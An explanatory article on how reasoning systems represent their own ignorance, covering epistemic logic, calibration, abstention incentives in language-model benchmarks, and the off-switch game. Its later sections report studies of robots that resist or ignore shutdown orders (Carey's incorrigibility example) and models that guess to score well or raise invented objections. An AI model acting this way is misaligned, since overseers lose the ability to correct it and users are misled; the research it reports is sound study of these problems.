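# How a reasoning system can represent the limits of its own knowledge

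## What it means to know, not to know, and to know that one does not know

Second-order knowledge is knowledge about what one knows and does not know. For example, a person who never learned Portuguese can say at once that she does not know the Portuguese word for "thimble". A pocket dictionary that lacks the word has nothing comparable, because none of its entries records that the word is missing. Philosophers, logicians, economists and computer scientists have all studied what a system needs in order to represent the limits of its own knowledge. Here, a system is anything that holds knowledge or beliefs, whether a person, a program or an idealised reasoner, and an agent is a system that also acts.

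Much of this work uses epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief. Medieval logicians discussed some of its problems, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the modern subject began with a 1951 work by G. H. von Wright, and its foundational text is Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Robert Aumann gave economists an equivalent framework in 1976, and computer scientists took up the subject in the following decade. Basic epistemic logic treats knowledge as all or nothing, so representing degrees of belief requires probability theory.

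### Ways of not knowing

Suppose a traveller asks a railway clerk whether the 7.40 runs on Sundays, and the clerk has no Sunday timetable. As far as she can tell, the train might or might not run. She does not know whether it runs, but she can know that she does not know.

Philosophers disagree about how to define ignorance. Fan (2025), in *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance*, lists three accounts: being ignorant of a statement p means not knowing p, not having a true belief that p, or knowing neither p nor its negation. The first account has an awkward result whenever p is false. Nobody can know a falsehood, so a clerk who knows that the train does not run counts as ignorant that it runs. The phrase "ignorant whether p" avoids this, because a system is ignorant whether p when it knows neither p nor its negation.

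The clerk can specify what she does not know by naming a question she cannot answer, such as whether the 7.40 runs on Sundays. She cannot do so by naming the truth she is missing. If she knew "the 7.40 runs on Sundays and I do not know that it does", she would know the first half, which would make the second half false. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher sees an advantage in describing ignorance by unanswered questions instead of unknown truths, because one can then specify what one does not know without contradicting oneself.

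Suppose the clerk has a Sunday timetable that is two years out of date, but she thinks it is current. It lists the 7.40, and by luck the train still runs. Her belief that it runs is true, but few philosophers would call it knowledge, and she does not realize that she lacks knowledge. If the railway has withdrawn the train, she also has a confident false belief. A search for missing entries in her store of information would not detect this error, because the entry for the 7.40 is present but wrong.

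A clerk who has never heard of request stops cannot ask whether the 7.40 train makes one, because she lacks the concept. This is unawareness. She has a different difficulty if a traveller asks her whether one could call at all sixty stations on the network within two days. The timetables on her desk contain all the information she needs, but she lacks computing time, since working out the answer might take her a month. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of their textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, describe the same condition in a puzzle where children must infer from one another's answers whether their own foreheads are muddy. A slow child may have all the information needed and still fail to make the inference.

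### Knowledge as truth in every state one cannot rule out

The standard model of knowledge starts from a set of states, which philosophers call possible worlds. In each state, every statement under discussion is either true or false. The system's information rules out some states, and the system knows something if it is true in every state that remains. Fagin and colleagues give the example of a man walking through San Francisco in sunshine, with no news from London. It is sunny in San Francisco in every state he considers possible, so he knows that it is sunny there. It is raining in London in only some of those states, so he does not know whether it is raining there. A reliable report from London would rule out some of the remaining states, and he would know more.

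Economists usually state this in terms of events. An event is a set of states: the event "it is raining in London" is the set of all states in which it rains there. The system's information divides the states into cells, such that the system cannot tell apart two states in the same cell and can always tell apart two states in different cells. Write P(s) for the cell that contains the state s. The system knows the event E at s when P(s) lies wholly inside E:

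K(E) = { s : P(s) ⊆ E }

Because K(E), the event that the system knows E, is itself a set of states, the model can represent second-order knowledge by applying K to it again.

A control program reads a gauge on a water tank. When the gauge works, it shows whether the tank is full. When it fails, it goes blank. This example has four states, w1 to w4, and E is the event that the tank is full.

| State | Gauge | Tank | States the system cannot rule out | Knows E? | Knows that it does not know E? |
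|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | blank | full | w1, w2 | no | yes |
| w2 | blank | not full | w1, w2 | no | yes |
| w3 | "full" | full | w3 | yes | no |
| w4 | "not full" | not full | w4 | no | yes |

The tank is full at w1 and w3, so E = {w1, w3}. The gauge is blank at both w1 and w2, so the system cannot tell them apart, and the cells are {w1, w2}, {w3} and {w4}. At w3 the system knows E, because the cell {w3} lies inside E. At w1 the tank is also full, but the system does not know E, because the cell also contains w2, where the tank is not full. The cell is the same at w2, so the system does not know E there either. At w4 the system does not know E because E is false, and it knows that E is false. Therefore K(E) = {w3}.

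The event that the system does *not* know E contains the remaining states, {w1, w2, w4}. The cells {w1, w2} and {w4} both lie inside this event, so at each of the three states the system knows that it does not know E. At w1 and w2 it also knows that it does not know whether the tank is full. At w4 it does know whether the tank is full.

This outcome holds for every E. K(E) is the union of the cells contained in E, so its complement is also a union of cells. No cell therefore contains both a state where the system knows E and a state where it does not, which means the system always knows whether it knows E.

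The system believes an event when the event holds in every state that it treats as possible. Unlike with knowledge, those states need not include the actual one. The gauge in the example sometimes goes blank, but it never gives a wrong reading. If we add a state w5 in which the gauge has stuck at "full" over a half-empty tank, and the system never allows for sticking, then at w5 it treats only w3 as possible. E holds at w3, so at w5 the system falsely believes that the tank is full.

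### Five principles and three standard packages

Logicians write the same ideas as symbolic sentences. Kp means "the system knows p" and Bp means "the system believes p". The other symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and → for "if … then". Most discussions of K focus on five principles.

| Principle | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq) | If the system knows that p implies q, and knows p, then it knows q. |
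| Factivity | Kp → p | Whatever the system knows is true. |
| Positive introspection | Kp → KKp | If the system knows p, it knows that it knows p. |
| Negative introspection | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | If the system does not know p, it knows that it does not know p. |
| Necessitation | from a proof of p, infer Kp | The system knows whatever the logic can prove. |

Necessitation is a rule of inference that applies only to what holds in all states. It differs from the formula p → Kp, which would make the system know every truth. A child's forehead can be muddy without the child knowing it, and necessitation does not apply here because the logic cannot prove that the forehead is muddy.

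Fagin and colleagues prove that all five principles hold in the model with cells. Distribution holds because if p → q and p are both true in every open state, so is q. Necessitation holds because a statement that is true in all states is true in the open ones. Factivity holds because the actual state always belongs to its own cell. The two introspection principles hold because every state in a cell has that same cell as its set of open states, so the system knows p either in all of the cell's states or in none of them.

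Distribution and necessitation hold no matter which states are open from which. The other three are guaranteed only if certain conditions are met. For factivity, every state must be open from itself. For positive introspection, if a second state is open from a first, and a third from the second, then the third must also be open from the first. For negative introspection, any two states open from the same state must be open from each other.

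The standard packages all include ordinary propositional logic, distribution and necessitation. S4 adds factivity and positive introspection, and S5 adds negative introspection to S4. KD45, the usual logic of belief, uses the operator B in place of K. Because beliefs can be false, it replaces factivity with consistency, the principle that the system never believes a contradiction, or ¬B(p ∧ ¬p). It keeps both introspection principles, so the system can identify what it does and does not believe, even when its beliefs about the world are wrong. The name lists the traditional labels for the axioms, with K for distribution, D for consistency, 4 for positive introspection and 5 for negative introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fagin and his co-authors, with many others, use S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief, whereas S4 is closer to Hintikka's own view of knowledge.

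S5 rules out ignorance of one's own ignorance, because negative introspection means that a system that is ignorant whether p always knows that it is. S4 allows it, but Kit Fine proved in *Ignorance of ignorance* (2017) that in S4 a system can never know that it is in this condition. Let Ip mean that the system is ignorant whether p, that is, ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p. Second-order ignorance, IIp, then means that the system is ignorant whether it is ignorant whether p. The proof is as follows.

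1. IIp implies Ip. A system that knew p would know that it knew p, by positive introspection, and so would know that it was not ignorant whether p. The same goes for a system that knew ¬p.
2. IIp also implies that the system does not know Ip. So IIp implies Ip ∧ ¬KIp: the system is ignorant whether p and does not know that it is. Fine calls this Rumsfeld ignorance, after the American defence secretary who spoke of "unknown unknowns".
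3. No system can know Ip ∧ ¬KIp. If it did, it would know the first half, so KIp would be true. By factivity the second half would be true as well, and that is ¬KIp.
4. A system that knew IIp would also know what IIp provably implies, by necessitation and distribution. Step 3 excludes that, so it cannot know IIp.

Step 3 leads to the same contradiction that prevented the railway clerk from naming the truth she was missing. Here, "I am ignorant whether p" replaces "the 7.40 runs on Sundays".

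### Logical omniscience

Distribution and necessitation together imply that a system that fits the model knows every theorem of the logic and every logical consequence of what it knows, an idealisation logicians call logical omniscience. If q follows logically from p, the logic can prove p → q. The system then knows p → q by necessitation, so if it knows p, it also knows q by distribution. For example, a system that knows the rules of chess also knows whether White can force a win.

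The idealisation leaves out the work of reasoning. Hintikka observed in 1962 that a person who knows p "may fail to see that p entails q", particularly when the statements are complicated. In the model, the clerk with the full set of timetables already knows whether the sixty-station tour is possible, and the slow child already knows whether his forehead is muddy. Fagin and colleagues openly accept that "knows" in their model means that something follows from the information the system has, whether or not the system could compute it. The standard model therefore cannot represent one of the conditions the clerk illustrated, the ignorance that only computing time would remove.

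One response is to keep K for this implicit knowledge and define a narrower, explicit kind. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern did this in the first logic of awareness, as Kubono and Tojo (2025) recount in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*. A system knows p explicitly when it knows p implicitly and is also aware of p. It can be aware of p without being aware of everything that follows from p, so explicit knowledge does not imply omniscience.

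### Calibration

A system can express uncertainty by attaching a probability to each of its claims. It is calibrated if those probabilities match how often the claims are true, so about 80 of every 100 claims it holds at 80% should be true. If only 60 are true, the system is overconfident at that level, and if 95 are true, it is underconfident. Calibration can only be measured over many claims, because a single claim is either true or false.

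A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. Suppose it rains on 50 out of 100 days. One forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every morning. Another gives a 90% chance on 50 mornings, and it rains on 45 of those days. She gives a 10% chance on the other 50, and it rains on 5. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones. Even she gave a 90% chance of rain on five days that stayed dry, so a calibrated forecaster can still make confident errors. Calibration determines how often errors should occur at each level of confidence, but doesn't identify which claims are false.

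## Why an instruction to admit ignorance is not enough

A railway might instruct its clerks to say when they do not know the answer to a traveller's question. A clerk who has no Sunday timetable can follow this instruction because she can see that the timetable is missing. But a clerk with an out-of-date timetable will read out a departure time and believe she has followed the instruction. The instruction does not help clerks notice that they do not know something; it only covers what to do once they have noticed.

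Language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, are often instructed to admit ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and added, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." On three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Getting three different answers to the same question is good evidence of ignorance, but nothing in the system compared the answers.

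### When answering pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses. Let p be the chance that the system's best answer is right. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when p, the chance of being right, is greater than t. Abstaining scores 0, so the system should answer if p is above t and abstain if it is below. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the answering rule to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. An examiner can also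 drop the penalty and award t points for abstaining, which changes the scale of the scores but not the best choice.

An instruction can state the confidence threshold t, but not the probability p that an answer is right, which varies from question to question and depends on the system. Suppose two systems would each get 60 of 100 questions right if they had to answer them all. One assigns a probability of 60% to every answer. The other assigns 90% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the remaining 50, of which 15 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, and both are told to answer only when their probability is above 75%. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining to answer scores 0. The first system never answers and scores 0, while the second answers 50 questions and scores 45 − 5 × 3 = 30. The scores differ only because the second system is better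 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The rule also needs probabilities that match how often the system's answers are right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that the rule is optimal if the system's confidence is well calibrated. Without good calibration, a system can lose points by following the rule. For example, if it assigns 80% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will answer all of those questions at t = 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

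### Asking, searching and delegating

A clerk who is unsure can also telephone head office. Suppose a search costs k points and has a chance s of turning up the right answer, and that a failed search leaves the system as well informed as before. Write v for the value of its best option without searching, which is either 0 or (p − t)/(1 − t), whichever is larger. A successful search raises this value from v to 1, so searching pays when

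s × (1 − v) > k

If t = 0.75, a search succeeds 60% of the time and each search carries a 0.1-point penalty, a system that is 80% sure should search before answering. Answering immediately is better than abstaining, but its expected score, v, is only 0.2. Searching adds an expected 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.48 points, well above the penalty. The system should answer without searching only when it is at least 96% sure. The same formula applies to asking a clarifying question, where s is the chance that the reply resolves the uncertainty.

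Delegation works slightly differently, because the helper may be wrong. If the helper is right with probability q and using it takes k points off the score, the system should keep the question for itself only when p exceeds q − k(1 − t). With a helper who is right 95% of the time and the same k and t as before, p must exceed 92.5%. For each new option, the system must therefore also estimate how likely the search or the helper is to succeed, and the comparison still depends on p.

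Even a system with a usable signal may fail to act on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that language models often recognised ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous, but overwhelmingly answered the same kind of question directly when it was simply put to them. According to *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), an online lesson edited by Luke Topfer, the models often judged 60–80% of the ambiguous cases correctly, yet even the model family that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Whether a system knows what its user wants is a separate subject, but these models had relevant information and did not use it to decide whether to ask.

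### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, whether a wrong answer or "I don't know", which amounts to setting t at 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best choice. Some reply other than an abstention must earn the point, so if the list of possible replies is finite, at least one has a positive chance of being right. That reply has an expected score above 0, while abstaining scores 0.

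The 2025 paper argues that this helps explain why models still hallucinate (produce plausible falsehoods) after training meant to prevent it. Nine of ten influential benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may score lower than a reply with factual errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but with a penalty of one point per error, it would score about −56 per 100 questions, against −5 for GPT-5-mini. Developers use scores like these to choose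 training data, designs and finished models, so when they select for accuracy, they also select for guessing.

Besides grading, their explanation covers the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model cannot work out facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, from other facts. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to decline these questions, but right-or-wrong grading does not reward declining.

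Other work accepts the incentive but questions how much new benchmarks would change. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies the same criticism to reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. If these favour confident and detailed replies, training will encourage fabrication whatever the benchmarks reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that reforming a benchmark changes the training signal only where developers also train on that benchmark. Over a long course of training, a penalty for errors may favour models that develop a better estimate of p, but stating the same penalty in a prompt, the text a model receives with a question, can only affect how the model uses the estimate it already has.

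Kalai and colleagues nevertheless propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, so that a model can adjust to the stakes. In the 2026 paper, they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

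Kalai and colleagues then added a simple source of evidence about p. The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. With a stated penalty of 1 point, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30, and it improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. On the ordinary accuracy test, with no stated penalty, the same procedure lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a test that states one differs from ordinary use.

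### What models do when told to admit ignorance

Moon tested the proposal on twelve versions of four small open models and distinguished three requirements for obeying the instruction. The model must be able to abstain, it must compare the threshold with a probability of being right, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability. An instruction that names "I abstain" as a permitted reply meets only the first requirement.

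Telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, adding this instruction raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. An evaluation that reported only the 91% would have made these models look very cautious, although they hardly responded to the stakes.

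Moon also supplied the missing quantity by showing models a candidate answer, stating the probability that it was correct, and asking whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, the models averaged 0.037. A signal is therefore necessary but not sufficient, since these models did not apply the threshold even when given the probability. They had only 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. Still, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar failure. As the stated penalty rose, models reported much the same confidence, which is reasonable because a penalty does not change how likely an answer is to be true. But they also kept answering when the penalty made abstaining the better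 choice.

Other experiments ask models to look for something wrong with the question. Handler, Bedi and Shah (*It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered*, May 2026) removed the correct option from 500 medical exam questions and gave them to five leading models. The models chose one of the remaining options in 55% to 81% of cases. Across this set and a second one, a prompt that stressed safety cut the average rate from roughly 70% to 48%. The prompt may have made the models better at recognizing broken questions, or more reluctant to answer any question. To tell which, an experimenter must also test the same prompt on valid questions.

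Telling a model to point out false assumptions can make it object to sound questions too. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, using real questions from an internet forum, 120 with a false premise and 120 without. With an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged a false premise. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false premises, but it also invented errors in 57% of the sound questions. For example, it objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, challenged sound questions slightly more often than those with a false premise.

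Wagner's explanation is that the instruction "moves the model's threshold, not its knowledge". When he asked Llama directly whether a question's premises were sound, it rated a sound question above an unsound one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because the ratings separate sound questions from unsound ones so poorly, lowering the threshold for objecting produces many false objections along with the correct ones.

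He then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate whether a question was sound. He added the instruction to check premises to only the 35% of questions that the probe scored as least likely to be sound. For comparison, he also added it to a random 35%.

| When the model is told to check premises | Llama: false premises challenged | Llama: sound questions challenged | Qwen: false premises challenged | Qwen: sound questions challenged |
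|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| For a random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| When the probe flags the question | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

With the probe, Llama made three justified challenges for each unjustified one, compared with about 1.3 when it always received the instruction, which was worded the same in both cases. But the model now missed more than half of the false premises. Noticing a false premise is also easier than correcting it. When Wagner always gave the instruction, an automated check could confirm a correct challenge for only 47% of Llama's false-premise questions and 61% of Qwen's.

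Training a model to admit ignorance, instead of instructing it to, runs into a similar difficulty. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, describes several methods that train models on examples of saying "I don't know". Some studies found that such training made models decline questions they could have answered, and findings conflict on whether the habit carries over to new subjects. The survey adds that there are reasons to abstain besides low confidence, since a question may have no answer or answering it may conflict with human values. A single confidence threshold does not cover all of these reasons.

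### Abstaining without representing ignorance

The argument so far shows that a system needs something that varies with whether it knows, but not that it needs an explicit representation of its own ignorance. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and prints "I don't know" in response to everything else. If asked for a birthday that isn't in its database, it prints those words because the lookup fails, without having any record that it lacks that birthday.

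The standard model of knowledge does not settle whether the water-tank control program represents its ignorance. When the gauge is blank, the model implies that the program knows that it does not know whether the tank is full. But that conclusion comes from an observer's description of the possible states, so it applies equally to a program that records what information it lacks and to one that merely shows a question mark when the gauge goes blank.

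Good abstention on one test does not prove that a system can tell what it knows, either. Wagner examined SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones, many of them philosophical. A classifier given only the words of a question, and no information about any language model, ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one 87% of the time. A system could therefore do well on SelfAware by declining questions that sound philosophical, without using any information about its own knowledge.

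One way to test whether a system declines a question because of its wording is to teach it the answer. If the system tracks its own knowledge, it should begin to answer, but if it goes by the wording, it will continue to decline because the wording has not changed. Another test is whether the same signal guides other decisions. If low confidence makes a system abstain, it should also make the system more willing to search or ask for help and less willing to bet on its answer. A trained habit of abstaining on certain kinds of question need not have any of these effects.

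By these standards, the lookup program does fairly well. If someone adds an entry to its database, it answers the corresponding question at once, and a programmer could easily make a failed lookup trigger a search instead of an apology. It seems reasonable to count the failed lookup as a signal of ignorance, although a narrow one, because the program, like the clerk with the old timetable, cannot detect a wrong entry. Which kinds of ignorance the signal tracks and which decisions depend on it matter more than whether it should be called "explicit".

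*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) looks for a signal of this kind in language models. The researchers first asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. The earlier confidence predicted abstention, with an effect about ten times as large as those of question difficulty, the availability of relevant text or features of the wording. Confidence that the models reported in words, in a separate step, also helped predict abstention.

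To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues compared the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, on questions it had answered with high and with low confidence. Adding the difference to the model's activity on other questions made it abstain less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This is much stronger evidence than a good abstention score, because it shows that changing an internal quantity changes the decision. However, they selected the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. The difference may therefore include some general inclination to abstain, although in a further analysis they attributed most of the effect to confidence. The experiment also didn't teach the model new facts, so it leaves open whether the signal would change along with the model's knowledge.

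When Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, the models abstained more often when the threshold was higher. The instruction could work because the models already had some estimate of their own confidence to compare with the threshold. But they did not follow it precisely. By Moon's account, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

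### Systems that direct their own learning

Who supplies the signal matters more when a system chooses what to learn. In the position paper *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that agents need their own metacognition to keep improving. They define metacognition as a process that monitors and regulates learning, with three parts: knowing one's abilities, the task and the available ways to learn; planning what to learn and how; and evaluating whether the plan is working. They argue that most current agents rely on extrinsic metacognition, in which human designers have fixed these parts in advance.

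When a person instructs an agent to reflect on its weaknesses, it is hard to say whether the agent's metacognition is intrinsic. For Liu and van der Schaar, that depends on who makes the decisions during learning. If the agent decides what to practise next, its metacognition is intrinsic, even if a human told it to reflect. On this view, an instruction can start the process, but the agent must still be able to find its weaknesses.

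They expect fixed designs to fail when the tasks change, since a method suited to one field may not work in another, or when the agent outgrows the method, for example by becoming better at producing solutions but not at checking them. Moon's experiments contain a small example of failure when the tasks change. He estimated p from a model's own judgement of whether its answer was correct, adjusted the estimate on questions with known answers, and applied the threshold outside the model. When the adjustment used questions from the test itself, this beat the models' own decisions at t = 0.5. When he adjusted the estimate on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another, it did worse than the models' own decisions at t = 0.75. Someone has to readjust such an outside mechanism whenever the questions change.

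There is less evidence that intrinsic metacognition would do better. Liu and van der Schaar's main example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Voyager uses a library of the skills it has acquired to choose its next task, and it outperformed a version that followed an expert-designed curriculum. This supports giving an agent a record of its own abilities and letting it plan from that record. But Voyager's designers fixed how it learned each skill, so its success does not show that an agent can judge and revise its own way of learning. Liu and van der Schaar favour dividing the work between humans and agents, and warn that agents that direct their own learning may develop unsafe behaviour unless human oversight develops with them.

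## When the system does not know what is wanted of it

A traveller asks a railway clerk for the next train to the coast. Two trains fit the request: the 9.10, which leaves first, and the 9.25 express, which arrives first. The clerk knows both times from the current timetable, but she doesn't know which train the traveller wants. His words are evidence about that, and so is his frown when she suggests the 9.10.

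A system that does not know what a person wants needs to assign probabilities to the possibilities and update them in response to instructions and corrections. Much of the research concerns the order to switch off. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist this order, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off, but an agent that is unsure of its goal may have a reason to comply.

### The off-switch game

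Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that aims to do whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. When considering an action, the robot can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait until the human either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3. The human knows which value is correct, but the robot knows only the probabilities.

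| The robot's choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

Waiting gains the robot 4.5 points over acting at once, because the human prevents an average loss of 0.3 × 15. She either lets the robot do what it would have done anyway or switches it off and prevents a mistake. The robot's own aim therefore gives it a reason to keep the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other choices and is strictly better whenever the action might be either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure the value is +10 gains 0.15 points by waiting.

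The result depends on a link between the human's decision and the value of the action. If the switch went off at random, like a power cut, waiting would be worth only a fraction of 2.5, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 15 = 7 − 11.5e

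Waiting for the human is worth more than 2.5 points only if the human's error rate, e, is below about 0.39. If the human errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 5.85 points. In the original paper the error rate is not fixed, and the human errs more often when little is at stake. The paper's example of a human too unreliable to wait for is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, who should not be able to reach an off switch.

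A robot that is certain of the value +10 gets 10 points by acting and 10 × (1 − e) by waiting, where e is the chance that the human makes the wrong decision. Waiting therefore never helps the robot, and it lowers the robot's score if the human can make mistakes. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a robot that must learn what a human likes from her choices, for example between risotto recipes. The human sometimes chooses at random between options she can hardly tell apart. They similarly find that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

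A designer who therefore makes the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies can cause it to choose badly. Suppose the human is wrong 45% of the time, so the robot should act at once, which earns 2.5 points on average. If the designer makes it treat +10 and −15 as equally likely, it will value acting at −2.5 and waiting at about −0.6, so it will switch itself off. As with the abstention threshold, a good choice depends on accurate probabilities.

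### Obeying the order or inferring the preference

With an off switch, the human can give only one order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who tells a robot in every round which of several actions to take. The actions differ in their features, as coffees differ in price and taste, and her preferences are the weights she gives these features. She usually orders what is best for her, but sometimes makes a mistake. An obedient robot follows every order, while an inferring robot estimates the weights from all her orders so far and takes the action that looks best, even if she ordered something else.

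If the inferring robot has a correct model of the human and makes the best use of it, it does at least as well on average as an obedient robot. It does strictly better unless the human never makes mistakes, in which case it always obeys. It can learn what she cares about from many orders, even though any one of them may be a mistake. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the inferring robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human.

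A wrong model can reverse this advantage. Suppose a coffee machine assumes that customers care only about price and taste. It offers a cheap coffee that tastes bad, an expensive one that tastes good, and a decaf halfway between them in both price and taste. A customer who avoids caffeine orders the decaf. However the machine weights price and taste, the decaf never comes out best, so the machine treats her order as a mistake and serves something else. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than an obedient robot. Robots whose models had unnecessary features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the obedient one. Milli and colleagues recommend a model with too many features over one with too few.

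They also devised a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The method works for a robot that chooses the weights under which the human's orders are most probable. If its model is adequate, such a robot should almost always follow a first order, because some weights will usually make that order the best choice. The robot obeys for ten rounds and checks whether it would have followed each order had it been the first. If it often would not have, it continues to obey. This improved the results of robots with missing features, and other robots did as well as before.

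*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that cannot be detected by checking how well the robot predicts orders. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. Suppose the robot cannot distinguish two actions, one good and one bad, and always performs the bad one. The human repeatedly orders the good one. As far as the robot can tell, it predicts her orders perfectly, so it concludes that its model is sound and stops deferring. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore that order indefinitely.

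### When the starting assumptions are wrong

Carey's main example is a programming error. A risky action is worth +2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot calculates +54 instead of −50. This faulty robot is still uncertain about what the human wants, but both values it considers possible, 2 and 54, are greater than the safe action's value of 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she says, even if she orders it to shut down. The human loses 50 points in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, the robot is not worth running.

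If the robot's code forces it to obey a shutdown order, the human can earn 0.9 points on average. But forced obedience fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey argues for a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove, even if that system contains serious errors.

A wrong prior (the probabilities a system starts with) can have the same effect. In the off-switch example, a robot that gives −15 a prior probability of zero can never learn that the action is harmful, because no evidence can raise a probability from zero. When the human reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that she is making a mistake. The same happens if the possibility is missing from its model. Carey doubts that a system could reason about every possible goal. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a setting with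 about 10^400 possible goals, but even a list that long can omit the right one.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses an example with building blocks to show that the prior can cause trouble even when it is not zero. A human and a robot have stacked one block on another and will each add one more. The human wants both new blocks at the side. The robot thinks she may instead want one at the side and one on top. She places her block at the side.

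The robot interprets this move as if she were building alone. Someone who wanted the other shape could have started with either block, so would have made this move only half the time. If the robot began with a 30% probability for the correct shape, it now calculates 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%. It still considers the other shape more likely, so it puts its block on top. The human cannot prevent this if the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape.

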